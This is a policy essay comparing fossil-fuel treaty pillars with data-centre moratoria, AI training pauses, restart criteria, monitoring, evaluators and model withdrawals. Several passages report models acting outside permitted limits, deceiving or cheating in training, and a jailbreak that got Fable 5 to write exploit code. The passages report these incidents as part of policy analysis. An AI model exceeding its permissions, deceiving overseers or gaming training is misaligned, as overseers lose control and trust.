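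Much of this demand is hypothetical. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, quotes the utility regulator's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, as saying that a lot of it "will not actually come here". Developers can apply for several locations and build at only one, and a 2025 state law now makes them disclose duplicate requests within Texas. Counting the whole queue as computing power that the pause prevented would overstate the pause's effect.

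The order also probably did not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or sites that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). The law firm Gibson Dunn advised clients in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the order "is not a moratorium on data center development".

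Abbott closed part of the gap on 21 September, when he asked the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until ERCOT had completed its review. After campaigners found that the agency was still clearing some projects, it suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a reprint of a Texas Tribune story. On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt data-centre approvals until the legislature passed new laws. Less than two weeks later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how data centres affect communities, and the agency resumed reviewing permits on 16 November.

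One of the first environmental permits after the restart went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase that will run on gas. Grid approvals may not have resumed, because the grid audit is still unfinished. ERCOT plans to report on 10 December, and the utility regulator plans to discuss the findings a week later.

Developers are hurrying to get permits before Hinojosa takes office on 19 January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. This resembles the green paradox in fossil fuel policy. Nancy Sims, a political scientist quoted in La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa*, says a moratorium could apply only to new projects because a governor cannot freeze one halfway through construction.

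Abbott's reasons were similar to Singapore's. In his letter, he asks what tax breaks and other public money each data centre receives or expects, where it gets its power and water, how it cools its machines, and what it does about noise and light. He does not ask what the computers will be used for, and the audit covers cryptocurrency mining as well as AI. These are sensible questions for a governor whose voters worry about their bills. Kern finds that rents have risen by nearly 50% in Abilene, which has one of the country's largest AI campuses.

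The motive for a ban determines what will satisfy the regulator. A company that builds its own gas plant relieves the grid, which removes much of the reason for a pause like Abbott's, but it can still train the same model. New York's one-year ban on data centres above 50 MW is also weak as AI policy. A developer could build just below that size, and such a site with suitable chips could exceed MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run in less than a day. People who fear advanced AI and people who fear higher electricity bills can support the same ban, but the second group will have little reason to keep it once they no longer expect their bills to rise.

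### A federal moratorium with conditions

A bill in the US Congress mentions dangerous AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March 2026, and *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, described it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June. PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report from the day of the announcement, described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

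The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers a site if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define, or if it can draw more than 20 MW and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. A smaller site would still fall under the bill if it ran AI at scale, though news reports could easily give the impression that 20 MW is a general minimum. For anyone worried about AI itself, this is a better definition than New York's.

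The bill would stop companies from starting or continuing to build data centres, and from upgrading existing ones. This is much harsher than New Zealand's law, which protected every existing permit, and harsher than what Sims thinks a Texas governor could do. Investors in half-built data centres would bear the loss.

This would be a conditional halt, meaning a stop that ends when stated conditions are met. Congress would first have to pass one or more laws that did the following:

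- require the federal government to approve AI products before release, to make sure that they are safe and do not threaten jobs, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the wealth of AI companies with the public;
- ensure that later data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, that they create union jobs, and that local communities can reject them.

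One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly, so no official or court could lift it by finding that the conditions had been met. Congress would decide whether a new law was good enough, and it could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, as New Zealand's Parliament did with the exploration ban. The conditions are best understood as a bargaining position, from which AI companies can see which laws to support if they want to build again.

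Of the building bans here, this one comes closest to combining two pillars of the fossil fuel treaty, although its sponsors do not present it that way. It would stop new projects, and it promises economic support. But the treaty's just transition would help miners and others who lose income because an industry shrinks, whereas the bill's support is for workers who would lose their jobs because AI grows. The bill offers nothing to the electricians and builders whose work would stop on the day it took effect, or to towns that expected the tax revenue.

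To deal with companies moving abroad, the bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. Singapore had no such power over Johor, but the United States has more leverage because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. A country that makes its own, such as China, could continue with those. The export ban would also press other governments to copy American labour and environmental rules that have little to do with model safety, and some would refuse for that reason.

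### Existing data centres can train new models

None of these measures restricts what the owner of a finished data centre does with it. The comparison with oil is weakest here, because a data centre that answers users' questions today can train a more capable model next month. An undeveloped oil field produces nothing, and closing the sea to new exploration does not make the wells on land more productive.

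Training and inference mostly use the same chips, so an operator can switch some of them from running a finished model to training by loading different software and data. Training also needs very fast connections between chips, because thousands of them must keep combining their adjustments to the model's weights. A site built only to serve users may not have these connections, but the largest AI campuses generally do. Some post-training is also easy to spread across sites, because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks and learning from the results, and the attempts are ordinary inference.

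We can estimate what one existing site could do. Oracle, which runs the Abilene campus for OpenAI, said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Kern reports that Epoch AI converts this to 618 MW. Suppose that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, achieves 40% of that during training, and needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling. These are rough figures for an H100, and newer chips do more with the same electricity. Then

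618,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 440,000 chips

440,000 × (0.4 × 10¹⁵) × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day.

At that rate, a training run at the site would pass MIRI's proposed ban threshold in about an hour and a half and match the estimated computation used to train GPT-4 in about 32 hours. Developers now rarely publish the size of their largest runs, but 10²⁷ FLOP, fifty times the GPT-4 estimate, is a reasonable round figure for a frontier run. Abilene could complete a run of that size in about 66 days. So if all new data centres were banned tomorrow, OpenAI could still train at least one more very large model at this campus alone, and probably several.

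Chips used for training cannot serve customers, so a company that switched them to training would lose revenue or have to ration its products. A ban on new data centres would make existing computing power scarcer and more expensive, so each training run would cost more in lost sales. This would discourage some training, but a company that expected a better model to win customers from its rivals might still accept a few months of slow service, especially if its rivals could not build new data centres either.

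The federal bill would not make such a switch easy to detect. It would require the Department of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, jobs and subsidies, but not on how the owner divides the computers between training and inference. Energy use might give some indication, though a busy site could draw similar power for either. To prevent the switch, a government would need both a building ban and a limit on training, and would have to inspect sites for compliance with both.

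### How long existing sites would last

Supporters of a building ban can reply that one more generation of models is tolerable if the ban prevents later ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, and the extra chips need space to house them. The table starts with the run of 10²⁷ FLOP above, increases the computation fourfold each year, and shows how long each run would take at Abilene if the site never grew.

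| | Size of run | Time at Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁷ FLOP | 66 days |
| After one year | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9 months |
| After two years | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.9 years |
| After three years | 6.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 11.5 years |

A training run of nearly three years makes little sense, because better methods would overtake it before it finished. The reply is therefore largely right, and training could not keep growing at its usual rate for long at one site.

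A company with several sites could continue to increase the size of its training runs for longer. Suppose it uses a tenth of its chips for its largest run and the rest for inference, experiments and smaller models. If it could link its sites well enough to devote every chip to one run, that run would have ten times the computation, equivalent to about 20 months of normal progress at fourfold annual growth. The real reserve is smaller, because the company would still need chips to serve customers and run experiments. A new company would have no such reserve.

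Owners could also increase a site's computation by replacing its chips. If new chips did 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, a site with a fixed power supply could almost double its computation in two years. The Texas pause would not prevent this in a building that already has its connection. The federal bill would prevent it if regulators treated new chips as an upgrade, which seems the natural reading. For an agreement on AI, the clause about upgrades may matter more than the better-known 20 MW threshold.

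Training methods would keep improving under a ban. If training computation grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective computation grows twelvefold, or about 3.6 doublings a year. With training computation fixed, the efficiency gain alone would give about 1.6 doublings. The true figure might be lower, because researchers test new methods on large numbers of chips and would have fewer to spare. On these assumptions, a strict global ban on building data centres would eventually cut the pace of progress by more than half, but only after companies had moved all the computing power they could from serving customers to training.

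## When OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training in 2026

Only a stop to training would close the gap that a building ban leaves. The closest thing to a trial came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, each halted part of their training, though no law required it. They did so because some models had acted outside their limits, and both companies worried that more capable ones would do worse.

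### What stopped and what went on

Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning (RL), a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. OpenAI counted its largest RL runs among its riskiest work because models often run code and use other software during RL.

OpenAI stopped first. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI announced no halt to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model mostly learns to predict text. The company made these decisions itself. Earlier that month it had decided to delay Astra, its next flagship model, and a White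 House official told reporters that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had put new safety and security requirements in place by then. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

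Anthropic followed on 31 August with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had paused training of unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks together with the software and scoring rules that a model trains with. Most RL resumed once Anthropic had built an automatic monitor for these environments. Some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand, and others until the company had a better monitor.

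Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented this as a public split between the two companies, but Anthropic was probably pausing some of its own training at about that time. This did not contradict its statement, because it never stopped training as a whole, but nobody outside the company could have known about the partial pause. The public also learned of OpenAI's two-week pause only after it had ended.

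OpenAI's second halt, which began on 20 September and lasted 11 days, was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that it covered all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference (running models that can act through other software) for the company's most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had used its own AI agents to attack its defences and had fixed the weaknesses they found. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October.

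Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stick to what it had permission to do. Shelving a release protects the public from a model, but the model already exists and its developer can still use it.

The last halt most resembles the fossil fuel treaty's first pillar. It is the only one that postpones a new model before training begins, much as a government blocks a new oil field by refusing to license it. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if its security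 and alignment work (making models behave as intended) has not progressed enough by January. General release of new frontier models is also on hold until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse.

### How far one company can slow the frontier

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week pause "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of how far the delay might set Anthropic back. But six weeks is about a ninth of a year, and in September he had written that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

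Rivals also kept going. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A company that stops alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. If it is three months ahead and stops for six weeks, the world's most capable model may arrive six weeks later than it would have. If it stops for a year, the rival passes it after three months and continues to advance the frontier.

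The same reasoning applies to countries. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. If every American company stopped, they could delay frontier progress by a year at most and would lose their whole lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would require China's cooperation or a way to stop Chinese developers from catching up.

### A halt that can end

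The fossil fuel treaty's first pillar has no restart date. New Zealand's exploration ban ended only because a new government repealed it. A permanent halt suits fossil fuels because the harm of burning a barrel of oil does not depend on how much scientists know about it. Carbon capture might one day become cheap, but nobody is proposing to close oil fields only until it does.

Most drafters of AI agreements propose conditional limits. MIRI's draft treaty would hold until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, and the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would pause only models that fail to satisfy the safety institutes. The danger of training a model depends partly on what its developers understand, so it can fall as they learn more.

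In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) judges a slowdown by whether the extra time would be useful. He doubted that it would be when people proposed a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can act on their own and sometimes deceive or cheat, so researchers have something to study. This is a good argument for using the time well, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which spent those years building the models.

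A conditional halt on training has to allow some training. OpenAI ran smaller training runs during its August halt to check its safeguards and gather evidence before restarting the largest one. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in flawed environments to learn how cheating in training leads to worse behaviour. An agreement that forbade all training would prevent this research and make it harder to meet the conditions for ending the halt. The fossil fuel treaty doesn't have this problem, because deciding whether a country may drill doesn't require test wells.

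### Deciding when to restart

Unlike a permanent ban, an agreement for a halt that can end has to specify what conditions would permit a restart, who decides whether they have been met, and what rules apply while the parties disagree.

#### Criteria

OpenAI's published conditions were mostly about its safeguards. Models that run code had to be better isolated from other systems, and automatic monitors had to cover all tool-using RL for models above a certain capability level. Outsiders could check conditions like these fairly easily, but a developer can meet them all with a model that still behaves badly. OpenAI also required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, but its announcement gave no figure or test for deciding whether the evidence was strong enough.

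The second halt came 23 days after the large run restarted. The August conditions may have been too weak, or better monitoring may have caught something that OpenAI would have missed in July, which would mean the new rules were working. An agreement would need to specify in advance whether a new incident counts as a failure that stops everything again.

Anthropic had tried a more detailed approach that spring. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty. It reinstated these only after repairing them, and each repaired environment needed a new certificate. This approach works when staff can divide a problem into separate items and fix each one. But human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings, and flawed environments stayed in use too long.

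A waiting period is a much simpler criterion. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help develop later models, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. He is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors and so make them arrive sooner. The table shows how much longer each generation would take if the developer had to wait before using each new model and that model then did all the work on the next one.

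| Time to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.1 times as long | 1.5 times | 1.75 times |
| 60 days | 1.2 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 30 days | 1.5 times | 3 times | 4 times |

The wait has a real advantage over a fixed cap on the size of training runs, because it slows development more as AI gets faster at building AI, while the cap weakens over time. The figures are upper limits, however, because a developer could keep working with its previous model during the wait, or advance in small steps and claim that none of them moved the frontier. The end of a waiting period is also no evidence that a model is safe, so Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait.

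#### The judge

In 2026 each company judged its own case. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which safeguards each risk requires, while it was deciding what to restart. OpenAI had sensible reasons to update the framework, but a company that can change the standard and then decide that it has met it is not a reliable judge of its own compliance.

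METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review was separate from the September halt. Training had resumed three weeks before they reported, and the review arrangements gave the evaluators no say in the restart.

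Anthropic has gone further. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had much the same access to its new models as its employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, an Italian news report. Amodei sees evaluators like these as the way to verify promises about pacing. They could usefully tell the public that a company had broken a promise, but only a government could make the company stop.

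Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such decisions to the industry. He notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in the lead has obvious reasons to favor a rule that slows everyone down. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, worries instead about government control. Freedom Bunker quotes him as arguing that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never addresses controlling the officials who could switch it off, and that the largest companies would end up writing the rules.

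Both have a point, so an agreement should probably separate the jobs. Evaluators inside the companies could gather the evidence, and a public body that neither builds models nor takes fees from companies that do could decide whether a model passes. Several governments would have to share control of that body, or each would suspect the others of passing their own companies' models.

#### Disputes

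The parties will sometimes disagree about whether the conditions for a restart have been met, so the agreement has to say what happens in the meantime. OpenAI has a small-scale rule of this kind, which favours stopping when there is doubt. When the company's monitors raise the most serious kind of alarm, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the work.

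Under Amodei's waiting period, work resumes after 60 or 90 days unless an agency extends the wait. But MIRI's draft and the federal moratorium on data centres would stay in force during a disagreement.

When training might be catastrophic, it seems right to favour stopping if there is doubt. But if one country can block a restart forever, a halt that everyone joined as temporary becomes permanent, and the others will be tempted to leave. As a compromise, a disputed halt could continue for a fixed period, perhaps six months, while an independent panel examines the evidence. If the panel found that the conditions for restarting had been met, no single government could overrule it. The United States and China would both dislike this, though each might accept it to bind the other.

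### Slow down together, ban, or keep going

People who favour slowing down mostly want it to happen across the industry. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed, calls for government support for an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. It does not commit its signatories to slowing down now. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean influencing when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. The organisation's earlier plan put an international agreement first, but it now thinks starting with domestic rules may be better.

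The idea of a coordinated pause predates the letter. *Coordinated Pausing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, discussed how developers could pause together if one of them discovered a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The events of 2026 fell well short of that, because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped different things for different lengths of time and made separate announcements.

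In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, then developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek an understanding with China. He says that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Parts of the second step are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so he wants governments to help. He would also keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

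Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the plan but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would not by itself prevent recursive self-improvement, because a company could still use its best model privately to build a better one.

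The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls instead for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The ban would have no fixed end date, and the statement does not name anyone to decide when scientists have reached a consensus.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill is the closest match to the fossil fuel treaty's first pillar in duration, but it covers less, because developers could keep training new frontier models until one came near the forbidden level. Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control". If the law used that definition, a company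 could argue that the ban no longer applied because it had learned to control its system. A judge would then have to decide much the same question as under a temporary halt.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits, but he says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi, a commentator who takes the dangers more seriously, answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's best safety practices are still "woefully inadequate" and that its racing to lead the field makes others race too.

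US President Donald Trump opposes any slowdown. He rejected Amodei's call by saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* attacked the proposal as a way to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance. Each objection makes the other more persuasive, because neither country wants to slow down if its rival refuses to. Trump could also veto a pacing law if the new Democratic majority in Congress passed one. However, he may object less to inspection than to delay. In September he signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies that, as Amodei notes, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

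### Anthropic's abandoned promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and removed that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

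Anthropic argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, but missing a goal does not stop a training run, though it may embarrass the company.

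The argument about pace is right that a company without a lead cannot delay the frontier by stopping. But every developer, including the least careful, can truthfully say that its own restraint would change little. A country deciding whether to leave its oil in the ground is tempted by the same argument. Anthropic already knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023, but by 2026 keeping it required a larger sacrifice.

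Yet Anthropic stopped some of its training later that year, although no promise required it to. It had good reason to stop, because a developer that cannot contain its models risks its own business as well as other people's computers. It was also ahead, and its new policy still allows for a pause in that case. OpenAI was arguably behind when it paused, so competition does not rule out restraint altogether, but its pauses lasted days or weeks. A treaty would sometimes require a company to stop for long enough to let a rival overtake it, and neither company did that. Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise is therefore also a reason to want an agreement that binds its competitors.

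## Withdrawing AI models already in use

The pauses of 2026 delayed new models but mostly left existing ones running, although OpenAI's September halt also stopped some use of its most capable models. The fossil fuel treaty goes further, because its second pillar is a managed wind-down of existing production. For AI, this would mean a timetable for using existing models less. Governments could withdraw particular models, limit who may use them, or cut the computation used to run them. MIRI's draft has no such timetable, and an AI agreement may not need one.

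### No budget to overspend

Burning all the fuel in existing fields and mines would exceed the carbon budget for 1.5°C, so staying within the budget means closing some of them early. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI, because nobody knows of a total number of FLOP, users or conversations that would lead to catastrophe, and running today's chatbots for another year does not use up a shared allowance.

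Most harm from using a model is more like a coal plant's soot than its carbon dioxide. Soot makes people ill, but filters catch much of it, and the air clears soon after the plant closes. Similarly, if a model helps someone write a scam or break into a computer, its developer can add safeguards or switch the model off. Such harm can justify withdrawing a particular model, but it is a weak reason to reduce the use of all models on a schedule.

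Using AI models for AI research differs from other uses because its effects add up over time. When a model helps researchers find a better training method, they keep the method after they switch the model off, much as carbon dioxide stays in the air after a power plant closes. But nobody knows how much more progress would be too much, so negotiators would still have no equivalent of a carbon budget to divide.

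### Whether present models are the danger

Many people who worry about AI think the danger comes mainly from systems that nobody has built yet. Scher and colleagues took this view, and their 2025 proposal lets existing models stay in use. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic worries that people might lose control of models that could fully build their own successors. The Decoder reports that the company wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Neither position would require anyone to give up a model they already use. A phase-out would also take away the benefits of existing AI and make an agreement harder to win support for.

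The opposing view is that the use of present models must shrink too, because they already do enough harm to justify it or because they speed up the creation of their successors. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* provides some evidence of harm, mentioning several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 that involved AI agents. But better containment might prevent most such incidents. The evidence that models speed up the creation of their successors matters more for a treaty, because a cap on the size of training runs does not address that effect.

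Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, reports that Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the figure uses a scale that Epoch AI developed, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

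Anthropic calls the index behind this figure a prototype. It compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also measures how much of the work Claude leads, which may differ from how much of the progress depends on Claude. Without Claude, Anthropic might lose much less than a quarter of its progress if Claude leads mostly routine tasks, or more if those tasks were holding up other work.

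METR, an outside group, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated on 5 November that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its researchers guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

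We can use these numbers to estimate how much a ban on using AI for AI research would slow progress at Anthropic. AI contributed 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, or about 0.7. Without that contribution, the company would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate, 38% slower than now. The ends of the confidence interval give reductions of about 27% and 51%. The effect could be larger if AI was already helping before October 2025. Even so, progress would continue at roughly its old speed, so this kind of wind-down could not replace a limit on new models.

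METR's estimate is also uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Employees who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but such estimates are unreliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to judge these effects accurately.

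The May review also found that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. This is a good reason not to leave present models alone until they can build a successor unaided. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's autumn assessment found that these models can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. They still seem to have sped up the work.

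Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, doubling about once a month. The 250-fold figure comes from Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which draws on the company's filing for its share sale. OpenAI is moving in the same direction, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) sets out its aim of building an automated AI researcher.

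The evidence does not support withdrawing ordinary chatbots from public use. It better supports limiting how AI companies use their best models in their own research. According to The Indian Express, the models accelerating Anthropic's work have not been released, so recalling every public model would not stop their use.

Such a limit would also help a cap on training last longer. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. The likely causes are therefore better methods and data, and a cap measured in FLOP restricts neither. Newell and Simms argue that a ban on new oil fields cannot last unless existing fields also close. Something similar may be true of AI, because companies could use their existing models to find methods that make a training cap obsolete.

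### GPT-4o's two retirements

AI companies already withdraw models regularly, and OpenAI's GPT-4o is the case that caused the most protest. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after users objected. OpenAI (2026) says these subscribers liked GPT-4o's warmth and needed more time to move some of their work, such as generating creative ideas, to another model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as people-pleasing and says some users had become attached to it.

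On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that it had improved the personality of its newer models, that nearly everyone had moved to GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* puts this at about 800,000 people, a rough figure equal to 0.1% of 800 million.

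The 0.1% figure makes GPT-4o look less popular than it was. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers but counted its users as a share of all users. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people trying to recreate the model. They could imitate its manner but could not copy it, because OpenAI had never published the weights.

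The retirement was also incomplete. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available through its API, the interface that lets developers build its models into their own software. Companies could therefore keep using the model in their products.

None of this reduced the use of AI, because OpenAI moved people to newer models, much as an oil company might close an old well because it has opened a bigger one. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that the company adjusted GPT-5.1 partly in response to people who liked GPT-4o, then retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT too, on 11 March. OpenAI now moves business customers to the newest models automatically and lets them keep older ones only for a limited time, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

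If an agreement stopped new models from appearing, companies would lose their main reason for retiring old ones. Models already in use might then stay in use for years. Withdrawing them would require a provision in the agreement.

### Fable 5's 18-day suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 is a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day. The order did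 not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as routine defensive work. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested them. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the ability that worried the government was still available in other models after Fable 5 was suspended.

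The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and these go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reports. Another developer could not work out from such a vague statement what its model would have to do.

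Developers who had been trying Fable 5 went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's older Opus models, according to The Next Web. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. The table gives the weekly volume of text that developers sent and the shares that went to Anthropic and to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

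| Week in June 2026 | Total, in trillions of tokens | Anthropic | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 | 19.1% | 0% |
| 9–15 June (Fable 5 released and suspended) | 29 | 20.7% | 0% |
| 16–22 June (GLM-5.2 released) | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 June | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% |

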